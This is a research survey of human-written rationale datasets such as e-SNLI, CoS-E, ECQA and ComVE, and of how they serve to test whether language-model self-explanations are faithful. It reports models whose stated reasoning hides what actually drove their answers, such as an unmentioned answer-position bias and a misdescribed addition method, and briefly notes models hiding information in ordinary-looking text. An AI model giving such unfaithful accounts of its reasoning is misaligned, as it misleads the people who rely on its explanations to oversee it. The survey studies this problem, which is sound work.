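# Human-Annotated Rationale Datasets as Tests of Whether Model Explanations Are Faithful

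## Explanations, human rationales and what faithfulness means

A rationale dataset is a collection of questions in which each correct answer comes with a person's justification for it. Crowdworkers usually supply the justification, either by marking words in the question or by writing a sentence of their own. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets with similar explanations, on tasks from movie reviews to school science exams. Researchers collected many of these datasets to train language models. Current models can explain their answers fluently on request, with or without such training, so researchers now also use the datasets to help test whether the reason a model gives for an answer is the actual reason it gave that answer.

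Many other papers assume that a model's written reasoning matches its actual computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the papers, they estimated that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument that fails if the written reasoning does not match the computation. Among papers on medical AI, the estimate was 14 out of 35.

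### Two tasks and three forms of explanation

Many of the tests use natural-language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the example that crowdworkers saw when they wrote sentences for SNLI, a corpus of about 570,000 such pairs. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick.

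The other common task is the multiple-choice commonsense question. One question in *CommonsenseQA*, a dataset by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), asks where on a river a person could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. The question doesn't state that water falls from above at a waterfall, so the model needs to have that knowledge already. In both tasks, the gold label is the answer marked correct in the dataset.

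Explanations of these answers come in three forms. A highlight consists of words selected from the input. For the premise that a race dog runs on the track and the hypothesis that it runs around his yard, a highlight might be "track" and "yard". A free-text explanation justifies the answer in the writer's own words. Wiegreffe and Marasović give this one for the same pair: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A structured explanation also uses ordinary language but has to follow a set form, such as a chain of facts that leads to the answer.

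Highlights are easy to compare by computer, but they often cannot explain the answers to commonsense questions. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The correct answer is "have fun". The human explanation adds that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time, which no selection of words from the question could express.

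Papers use the word "rationale" in different ways. In its narrower sense, a rationale is a person's recorded justification for the gold label, given as highlighted words or as text. A model's explanation of its own answer is a self-explanation. The two may read alike, but a rationale justifies an answer that someone has declared correct, while a self-explanation is supposed to account for what the model did.

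### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose a model reads the premise about the two running dogs and the hypothesis "The dogs are sleeping", and answers "contradiction". Its explanation is that dogs cannot run and sleep at the same time, which most people would accept. But suppose the model also answers "contradiction" to nearly every hypothesis that contains the word "sleeping", whatever the premise. In that case the word alone produced the answer. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because it mentions the decisive word but misdescribes how that word led to the answer.

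SNLI makes this shortcut available. Its premises are photo captions, which tend to describe activities, and a crowdworker who needs a false sentence can contradict almost any activity by writing that somebody is asleep. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted 1,747 hypotheses with "sleeping" in a large sample of SNLI and found that 84% were contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. A model can learn such a shortcut and also learn to write good explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model could become good at both predicting labels and explaining them without using any shared information for the two tasks. They quote the developers of one model that explained its answers,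 who warned that it "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. In the example, "I answered 'contradiction' because the hypothesis contains 'sleeping'" would be faithful, but few readers would think it a good reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this definition that bear on human rationales. Evaluators of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They should not use gold labels either, because wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones, and a gold label reflects someone's view of what the model should have done. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, add that a question may have several good justifications, or the model may have relied on a spurious pattern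 that no annotator would write down. Comparing a self-explanation with the human rationale therefore does not by itself establish whether the self-explanation is faithful.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words as important whenever its answer is correct, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions with the system's help, even though every explanation would be false.

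They also ask researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing and instead assess how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or kind of input. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Some recent evidence fits this graded view. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the self-explanations of every model tested helped other models predict its behavior. For the best-performing models, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, a substantial improvement that still left most of the errors in place.

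Barez and colleagues define faithfulness in more detail for written reasoning, with four requirements. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must meet proper standards such as logical correctness. They concede that the fourth requirement is not strict, because a model can itself reason badly, yet they also call the four jointly necessary. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an accurate report of a bad inference is still faithful, which seems the better rule for tests that must cover wrong answers.

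### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation

A model can answer and then explain its answer (predict-then-explain), or write an explanation and then answer (explain-then-predict). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built both kinds of system for *e-SNLI*, which adds human explanations to SNLI. In their predict-then-explain system, a classifier chose a label based on the two sentences, and another component wrote an explanation that began from that label. In their explain-then-predict system, one network wrote an explanation based on the two sentences, and a separate network chose a label from the explanation alone.

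Generating the explanation before the label lowered accuracy slightly, from 84% to about 82%. The researchers graded explanations by hand on 100 test examples, and the share of good ones rose from 35% to 50%, or to 64% with an attention mechanism. Camburu and colleagues argued that this justifies more trust that the model chose correct labels for the right reasons. But the grades measure only whether an explanation justified the label, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The design is a stronger reason for that trust, since the network that chose the label saw only the explanation.

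Today a single language model usually writes both parts, which removes this guarantee. In predict-then-explain, the model writes the answer first, so the explanation cannot have produced it. In explain-then-predict, which includes chain-of-thought, the explanation can influence the answer but need not, because the model still has access to the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that a system that must justify an answer before giving it may first have to choose the answer implicitly. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which the correct option in a prompt always appeared in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position on new questions, but the reasoning they wrote before answering never mentioned the position.

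Siegel and colleagues separate two properties. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depended on the explanation, so only an explanation that comes before the answer can have it. Researchers can measure explanatory faithfulness whether the explanation comes before or after the answer.

Whether an answer depends on an explanation should be measured separately from whether the explanation describes the decision accurately, because an answer can depend on a text that describes the decision badly. Siegel and colleagues mention models that come to use words differently from people, or that are under pressure to hide information in ordinary-looking sentences. A reader who took such a text at face value would learn little about the decision. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced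 it, but may still correctly name the word that decided it. For some tasks, the model may not need the text at all. In Siegel and colleagues' own runs, the largest of Meta's open Llama 2 models got 85.5% of the e-SNLI labels right when it answered first and 74.9% when it explained first, so asking for the explanation first changed some of the decisions it was supposed to explain.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) keep this division in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They sort tests of whole reasoning chains into those that check whether the answer depends on the reasoning and those that check whether the reasoning discloses influential parts of the prompt. They add the question of whether each step depends on the earlier steps that the text presents as its support.

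### Why researchers change the input

A test of whether an explanation is faithful would ideally compare it with the model's true reason for its answer, but that reason is usually unknown. The model produces its answer through a long series of numerical operations that don't include readable reasons, and asking it again yields only another self-explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it arrived at the answer. They call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful".

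Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its internal computation. Barez and colleagues recount a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Internal analysis found some features that worked like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others that did ordinary addition. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup.

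According to Barez and colleagues, the fine-grained methods for such checks often scale poorly, those that need less computation give coarse or merely correlational results, and most methods examine one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, although reasoning runs over longer stretches of text. Another practical obstacle is that many models are open to outsiders only through an interface that returns text, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) note in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*

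Researchers therefore change part of the input, keep the rest the same, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they have found one thing the answer depended on, without examining the model's internals. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, the premise is that three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 gave "neutral" a probability of 75% and "contradiction" 24%. After the researchers inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the probability of "contradiction" rose to 94%. The model's new explanation, that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny, includes the inserted word.

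The same method applies to the sleeping dogs example. A researcher could replace the running dogs in the premise with dogs curled up in a basket with their eyes closed. If the model still answered "contradiction", the running it cited in its explanation would appear not to be the reason for its answer.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies the idea to a single inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the word if, and only if, inserting it changed the decision. Without the "only if", an explanation that repeated the whole input would pass, though it wouldn't show which words influenced the decision.

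Researchers dispute how much such a test proves. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this sort check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but they think it is not sufficient, since a model might produce consistent answers and explanations through quite different internal processes. Siegel and colleagues reply that if inserting a word changes the output, the model's reasoning in that context depends on that word, and an explanation either reflects this dependence or does not. The reply seems right, but it shows only that the word mattered, not how the model used it.

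Interventions can also mislead in several ways, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues. The same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and removing a comma can change an answer, so a different answer after an edit may not be due to the edit's meaning. If researchers delete words, the model may rely on what it learned in training and give the same answer. Heavily edited text may be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

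### What human rationales are for

Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses of human justifications. They can provide an extra training signal that helps a model get more answers right, teach a model to produce explanations along with its answers, and serve as a standard for evaluating a model's explanations by how closely these agree with the human ones.

Wiegreffe and Marasović state that the third use measures plausibility. A model's highlights count as more plausible the more they overlap with the human ones, but faithfulness needs a different check. A faithfulness test can therefore use a rationale dataset without comparing the model's explanations with the human ones. Siegel and colleagues took their questions from three such datasets and preceded each question with 20 worked examples that included human explanations. They scored only whether the model's explanation mentioned the inserted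 word. They caution that, in this setup, the human explanations in the examples can affect measured faithfulness as much as the choice of model does.

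## Free-text explanation datasets: e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA

Many faithfulness tests draw on three datasets of human-written explanations. e-SNLI adds explanations to the sentence pairs in SNLI, while CoS-E and ECQA both add them to questions from CommonsenseQA. In all three, annotators were given the gold label and had to write an explanation justifying it.

*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) lists the size of each dataset and the average length of its explanations. CoS-E has two versions because CommonsenseQA has two.

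| | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | NLI, 3 labels | question, 3 options | question, 5 options | question, 5 options |
| Training items | 549,367 | 7,610 | 9,741 | 7,598 |
| Validation items | 9,842 | 950 | 1,221 | 1,098 |
| Test items | 9,824 | none | none | 2,194 |
| Average length (tokens) | 16.0 | 16.1 | 9.0 | 63.6 |

### How Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI

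The SNLI workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each photo caption, which makes the three labels about equally common, according to *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

To build e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label. Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then used those words to write an explanation of why the label was right.

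e-SNLI's annotation rules depended on the label. For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, to keep them from confusing the two sentences. These rules make the highlights less useful for judging a model's own highlights. The written explanation for an entailment pair had to justify every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise, while one good reason was enough for a neutral or contradictory pair.

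In one item, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The gold label is contradiction, and the worker's explanation reads "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

Workers also had to write explanations that make sense without the two sentences. The researchers preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women." Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against treating this as a requirement for every good explanation. A model's explanation that refers back to the premise can be good, but it will look less like the e-SNLI text.

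Software in the browser rejected any explanation that had fewer than three tokens or copied either sentence. Each explanation also had to include at least half of the words the worker had highlighted, with the same spelling, and some words the worker had not highlighted, since an explanation has to connect the key words to each other. Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation per item for the training set and three per item for the validation and test sets, about 608,000 in all. They report that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, but this cannot be right, since the total would then be more than five million.

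### Errors and agreement

After collection, the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 explanations and noticed that some workers had pasted both sentences into a stock phrase, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". They listed 56 such templates, searched the whole dataset for explanations within ten edits of a template, and had workers rewrite the matches, which made up 11% of the dataset.

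They also graded the sample by hand from 0 to 1, giving partial credit to explanations with only some of the required reasons. The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a random sample with equal shares of the three labels would give an overall rate of about 12%.

Entailment did worst partly because its rule was the strictest. Workers had an incentive to keep their explanations short, so they often justified only one part of the hypothesis. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is also little more than a shortened premise, and workers just repeated it. If an evaluation treats these explanations as the only right answers, a model that gives all the reasons will often score lower than one that learned to stop after the first, because the reference gives only one.

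Camburu and colleagues measured how similarly people write by comparing the three explanations for each test item using BLEU, a score that comes from machine translation. BLEU counts how many of a text's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in one or more reference texts. It combines the counts into a number from 0 to 100 and lowers the score of texts that are too short. The third explanations scored 22.51 when compared with the first two for each item.

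A score this low does not show that people disagreed about the reasons, because "A dog is an animal" and "Dogs are animals" give the same reason without sharing a word. Explanations can also contradict each other while sharing almost every word, as "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person" do.

Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU is not reliable for this task and graded the explanations by hand instead. The predict-then-explain system scored 22.40, almost the same as human writers scored against one another, although only about a third of its explanations were correct. The explain-then-predict system with attention scored 27.58, which is higher than the human writers' score.

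According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023), one reason for the failure is that an NLI item limits what a good explanation can look like much less than a source sentence limits a good translation. In the validation set, the longest explanations average about 18 tokens and the shortest about 9. Researchers therefore tend to compare explanations by hand for 50 to 100 items, which is slow, covers little of the dataset and is hard for others to repeat.

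### The templates that stayed

The filter targeted explanations that copied whole sentences. Many explanations that passed it still follow a pattern, filled in with only the relevant words. For the premise that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck and the hypothesis that a man is touching a truck, the e-SNLI explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

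*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) reports that the explanations in e-SNLI largely follow templates specific to each label. Entailment explanations often take the form "X implies Y", neutral ones "Just because X, doesn't mean Y", and contradictions "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". The researchers call this "a natural consequence of the task" and of SNLI, and note that they never asked for it. They used the templates to build new inputs for a model by swapping one label's template for another's.

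Their explanation is plausible. Every e-SNLI explanation has to state one of three relations between two short sentences, and English has only a few convenient ways to do that. SNLI narrows the choice further because its sentences describe everyday scenes, where a contradiction is often just two things that one person cannot do at once.

Wiegreffe and Marasović question whether the original filter made sense. They note that the researchers threw out explanations that matched 56 templates as uninformative, and later found 28 templates among those they had kept. If people naturally explain a task in a fixed form, they argue, dataset builders should find this out in a pilot study and write the form into the instructions. They also ask builders to warn users that the form can influence models, and cite a case in which models trained on e-SNLI wrote template-like explanations for a different inference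 task.

Templates don't seem to be a flaw in themselves, since a template that includes the decisive words can be a good explanation. They are a problem for evaluation because the choice of template depends on the label. A model that answers "neutral" and begins its explanation with "Just because" will share several words with the human text even if its reason is wrong. The template can also reveal the label by itself. A classifier that read only the explanations got about 97% of the labels right.

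### CoS-E

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected CoS-E in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* to help models answer CommonsenseQA questions. Mechanical Turk workers saw the question, the options, the correct answer and the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" They highlighted the relevant words in the question and wrote a short explanation that could serve as the commonsense reasoning behind the answer.

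One question is why people couldn't understand a man after he got drunk, and the options are "lower standards", "slurred speech" and "falling down". The explanation for "slurred speech" is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

The instructions for CoS-E were much looser than those for e-SNLI. They did not specify what an explanation had to cover or require it to stand on its own. The browser checked that workers had highlighted something, written at least four words and not merely copied part of the question or an option. The researchers later removed stock sentences, such as one saying that the answer is the only correct option, and collected new explanations for those questions. Each question has only one explanation, so the dataset cannot be used to measure agreement between writers.

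Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations remained noisy but considered them good enough to train a language model. In the first version, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer. Others mention the wrong options because the workers argued by ruling them out.

The second version has worse faults. Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" as the explanation for 529 different questions, and one person probably wrote all of these explanations. "Health complications" appears 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the 10,962 explanations. Some others are nonsense, such as "american horror comedy film directed" for a question about what Sarah thought boys had, where the answer is "cooties".

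If an evaluation used these texts as the right answers, a sensible explanation would score close to zero on those questions. The texts would mostly add noise to a comparison of two good models, but a model trained on the same dataset could learn to produce the pasted sentences and get credit for them.

### ECQA

Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, wanted explanations that deal with every option. They hired a private firm, whose staff saw the question, its five options, the correct answer and a concept label that comes with each question. For each question the annotator wrote three things:

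- positive properties, which are single facts that support the correct option
- negative properties, which are single facts that rule out the wrong options
- a free-flowing explanation that combines all these facts in a short paragraph.

The researchers asked annotators to write at least one property per option, in simple sentences, without repeating information from the question and options. The same person annotated all the questions that shared a concept label, to keep the facts consistent. A separate team at the firm checked quality, and the researchers made random checks. On average, a question has about two positive properties, four negative ones and a free-flowing explanation of about 50 words. Aggarwal and colleagues report 10,962 annotated questions, slightly more than the total of the splits in the table. Their annotators marked 32 questions as ambiguous.

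CoS-E and ECQA cover the same questions, so their explanations can be compared directly. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the options outside, park, roof, tree and air. The correct answer is "air". The whole CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation describes a frisbee as a concave plastic disc for skimming through the air in an outdoor game, so in play it is most likely to be in the air. It adds that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, and that the remaining options are possible only after play.

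This question also shows why the negative properties are hard to write. A frisbee in play is usually outside, often in a park. Since these options aren't false, ECQA has to argue that they fit less well than "air". Three judges each rated 100 samples from 0 to 2, and gave the top score to 83% of the positive property sets but only 67% of the negative ones.

A second group of three judges compared the two datasets' explanations for the same 100 questions. On average, they preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases and CoS-E in 0.3%. ECQA was written to meet most of the criteria, such as refuting the wrong options, so the large gap is not surprising. But the judges also preferred ECQA for avoiding redundant content in 76% of cases, even though its explanations are about seven times as long as CoS-E's.

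Yao and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they help a model answer. They fine-tuned T5, a mid-sized language model from Google, to answer questions with or without the human explanation in the input. Accuracy rose from 69.5% to 87.8% with CoS-E v1.0 explanations and from 57.2% to 98.9% with ECQA explanations. They conclude that CoS-E is useful to models despite its poor reputation. But models that had never seen explanations in training did better when given ECQA explanations and worse when given those from CoS-E.

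The gains are weak evidence that the explanations are good, because the writers knew the correct answer. An explanation that names the correct option, or rules out the other four, can reveal the answer to the model even if it gives no good reason. Rajani and colleagues call their own version of the experiment unfair for this reason.

If model explanations were scored by how well they match the human-written ones, the score would depend on how long an explanation the dataset's builders had asked for. A model that answers "air" and explains that players throw the frisbee to one another through the air has given a good reason, but its explanation would match the ECQA paragraph badly because it doesn't describe a frisbee or explain why the other options fit less well. An explanation that worked through all five options would match the one-line CoS-E text badly.

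### Do the explanations hold up as arguments?

The error rate of e-SNLI comes from its creators, who checked only whether an explanation gave the required reasons. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) applied a stricter standard in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* They drew samples of 100 items from e-SNLI and from two datasets of science questions, WorldTree and QASC, using only entailment pairs from e-SNLI. Trained annotators translated the premise, explanation and hypothesis into formal logic, then decided whether the hypothesis follows from the other two.

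They sorted the e-SNLI explanations as follows:

| Verdict | Share of e-SNLI sample |
|---|---|
| Valid, and every part needed | 31.37% |
| Valid, but with redundant parts | 31.37% |
| Invalid, but one plausible extra premise would fix it | 17.65% |
| Logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all" | 9.80% |
| No recognisable argument | 9.80% |

The first group includes the explanation "A violin is an instrument", which connects a woman playing the violin to a woman playing an instrument. In the second group, one item has the premise that four people are bandaging a head wound and the hypothesis that people are bandaging an injured head. Its explanation, "People are bandaging an injured head wound", only repeats the premise and hypothesis. An evaluation that used this explanation as the correct answer would give a model credit for restating the hypothesis.

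The paper's main conclusion, that most human explanations are invalid arguments, holds on average across the three datasets but not for e-SNLI, where 37% were invalid. The e-SNLI figures are also rough. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 51, so they seem to come from about half of the 100 items. Two annotators who judged the same items agreed 75% of the time.

An invalid argument is not always a bad explanation. Valentino and colleagues attribute the missing premises in human explanations to people's habit of taking shared knowledge for granted, which is normal in conversation because spelling out every step would be tedious. But an evaluation should not penalize a model for including the missing step, as a comparison with the human text would.

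Computers can now do part of this checking. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) used a language model to translate the sentences into logic, and Isabelle, a program that searches for and checks proofs, to test whether the hypothesis follows. For example, "A violin is an instrument" becomes the rule that anything that is a violin is an instrument, and the proof succeeds. With GPT-4 as the translator, Isabelle verified 36 of 100 e-SNLI explanations as written. It verified 84 after GPT-4 revised the explanations for up to ten rounds, each time in response to the step that failed.

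The researchers warn that low starting rates often came from mistakes in the translation, so the 36% does not show that most e-SNLI explanations are faulty. Their next paper, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), supports this. They ran four models with an older and a newer translation method on the same 100 e-SNLI items. The share that passed as written ranged from 13% to 41%, although the human text had not changed. The best combination reached 95% after revision.

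The individual failures are more informative than the rates. In one item, a man and a woman sit on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that there are people outside. The explanation is "A man and woman are at the park." Isabelle could not complete the proof because the text doesn't include the premise that people at a park are outdoors, which any human reader would assume.

### When people give different reasons

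Even a flawless explanation may be only one of several possible explanations for a label. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations into eight categories of reasoning, including word meaning, logical conflict, information that the premise doesn't mention, and knowledge of social norms. It found that, of 1,002 e-SNLI items with three explanations each, 613 (61%) had explanations in more than one category. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction, and 48% for neutral.

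In one item, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Both explanations support the label. If the dataset had kept only the first explanation, a model that mentioned Alaska would have failed to match it.

The figure of 61% probably overstates how often people's reasons really differ. The categories are fine enough to separate "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" (logical conflict) from "Tall and short are not the same" (word meaning), which most readers would call the same reason. The researchers also split long explanations into parts, so one person's text could count under two categories. Two people who applied the categories to a separate sample did agree closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement beyond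 chance, and 1 is perfect.)

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) used a stricter standard and found a lower rate. It counted only cases where people chose the same label but gave very different explanations, which occurred in about 13% of items. Its dataset, LiveNLI, has at least ten explanations for each of 122 items from MNLI, a later corpus modelled on SNLI with more varied text.

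LiveNLI was also built differently from the three main datasets. Its annotators chose their own labels, could pick more than one, and explained their choices. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation "ecologically valid" when the same person supplies the label and the explanation. The explanations in e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA don't meet this condition. Some of their writers may have doubted the label they had to defend, and Wiegreffe and Marasović say such an explanation may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

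In one LiveNLI premise, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks so dead. The hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Annotators gave about two thirds of their label weight to contradiction and one third to neutral. One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because the same person might also complain about the summer heat.

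If a model gave the third answer, an evaluation with a single gold label would wrongly mark that answer incorrect and then compare the model's explanation with a reason for a label the model hadn't chosen. The result would not show why the model chose neutral.

### Disagreement or mistake?

Annotators can disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) presents ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels per item. Its SNLI and MNLI items are those on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) report in *VariErr NLI* that most ChaosNLI items still divided people after 100 labels. In LiveNLI, people gave different labels, with sensible reasons, even for the 12 items on which all five original annotators had agreed. Some of the disagreement was error, though,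 as Jiang and colleagues found six responses that came from misreading the sentences.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate annotation errors from legitimate differences in labelling. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and wrote a sentence to justify each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people judged every label-explanation pair, including their own, without seeing who had written it.

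Annotators approved 89% of their own explanations, and 83% of the explanations had approval from at least two of the other three annotators. The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator still approved their own explanation for it, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one such label. After this check, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each.

In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts that arrive already printed) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the premise gives only a lower limit. One chose entailment, but everyone, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation for it. Another chose contradiction, explaining that the text says 5 or 6 cents and not $5. That annotator later withdrew the explanation, but two of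 the others accepted it.

A second round of judgments removes some errors but does not always settle which explanations are good. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the VariErr judgments to estimate how much disagreement comes from difficult items and how much from stable differences between annotators. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) applies the LiTEx categories to LiveNLI and VariErr to compare annotators' reasons, both when they chose the same label and when they chose different ones.

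These datasets mostly contain items on which people had already disagreed, so their rates of disagreement do not apply to e-SNLI as a whole. They do show the limits of collecting only one explanation per item. In the e-SNLI training set and all of CoS-E, an unusual explanation might be a mistake or the only recorded example of a good reason that other people would also have given.

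## Minimal-pair datasets: ComVE, edited inference examples and contrast sets

The explanations in e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA give people's reasons for thinking an answer is correct. Minimal pairs provide similar information without anyone having to give a reason. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ by a few words and have different correct answers. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words with different meanings that differ by a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat" (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*).

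The two texts in a minimal pair have the same topic and style and nearly all the same words, so the difference between their correct answers must come from the words that were changed. Those words resemble a highlight, which records one annotator's opinion about which words matter. Other people can only agree or disagree with that opinion, but anyone can check an edit by reading the new version and deciding what its correct answer is.

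### ComVE

For ComVE (short for Commonsense Validation and Explanation), Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, combined minimal pairs with written reasons and used them in a public competition. Their example pair is "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge". The dataset has 11,997 items with eight sentences each:

- two similar statements, only one of which makes sense
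- three options for why the other statement does not make sense, only one of them correct
- three reference reasons written by different people.

The correct option also serves as one of the reference reasons, so an item really has seven different sentences.

The competition had three subtasks. In the first, a system had to pick the statement that does not make sense. In the second, it had to choose the correct reason why it does not make sense. In the elephant example, the options were that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge, that elephants are usually gray while fridges are usually white, and that an elephant cannot eat a fridge. In the third, the system had to write a reason itself.

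For each item, a single Mechanical Turk worker wrote both statements and all three options. The two statements had to be about the same length and rely only on everyday knowledge. The wrong options had to make sense on their own, and preferably reused words from the nonsensical statement, so that a model could not dismiss them as false or off topic. Workers could take ideas from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of simple facts. For example, "restaurants provide food" and "hospitals provide medical care" could inspire a pair about where somebody went for treatment after a car crash. The researchers checked the submissions by hand and accepted about 30%.

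Two other workers then each wrote another reason why the same statement was nonsensical. They were not allowed to mention the sensible statement or simply add "not" to the nonsensical one.

The correct reasons are still partly recognizable from their wording. In the training set, negative words such as "not", "no" and "cannot" are about three times as common in correct reasons as in wrong ones. In the validation and test sets, which the researchers checked more strictly, they are about 40% more common. This is hard to avoid because a reason why something can't happen often includes a negative word, but a model could often use these words to choose the right reason without the relevant commonsense knowledge.

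*ECNU-SenseMaker at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Zhao, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that came first at choosing reasons. It also reports scores for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, trained on the task.

| Subtask | People | Best system in 2020 | BERT (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the nonsensical statement | 99.1% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| Choose the reason | 97.8% | 95.0% | 82.3% |
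| Write the reason (judges' rating, 0 to 3) | 2.58 | 2.10 | – |

Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the success came from leakage, since the best systems had trained on the same kind of material that workers used for ideas. The competition also scored the written reasons with BLEU, which worked no better here than on e-SNLI. One team found that repeating the nonsensical statement as its own explanation would have scored 17.23, enough for fourth place among 17 entries.

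These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 newer models on ComVE, e-SNLI and ECQA in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, and found that accuracy rises with size within each model family. The best systems of 2020 were already within about two points of people at picking the nonsensical statement, so ComVE leaves little room to measure further progress in common sense. Researchers still use it to test explanations, most recently in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

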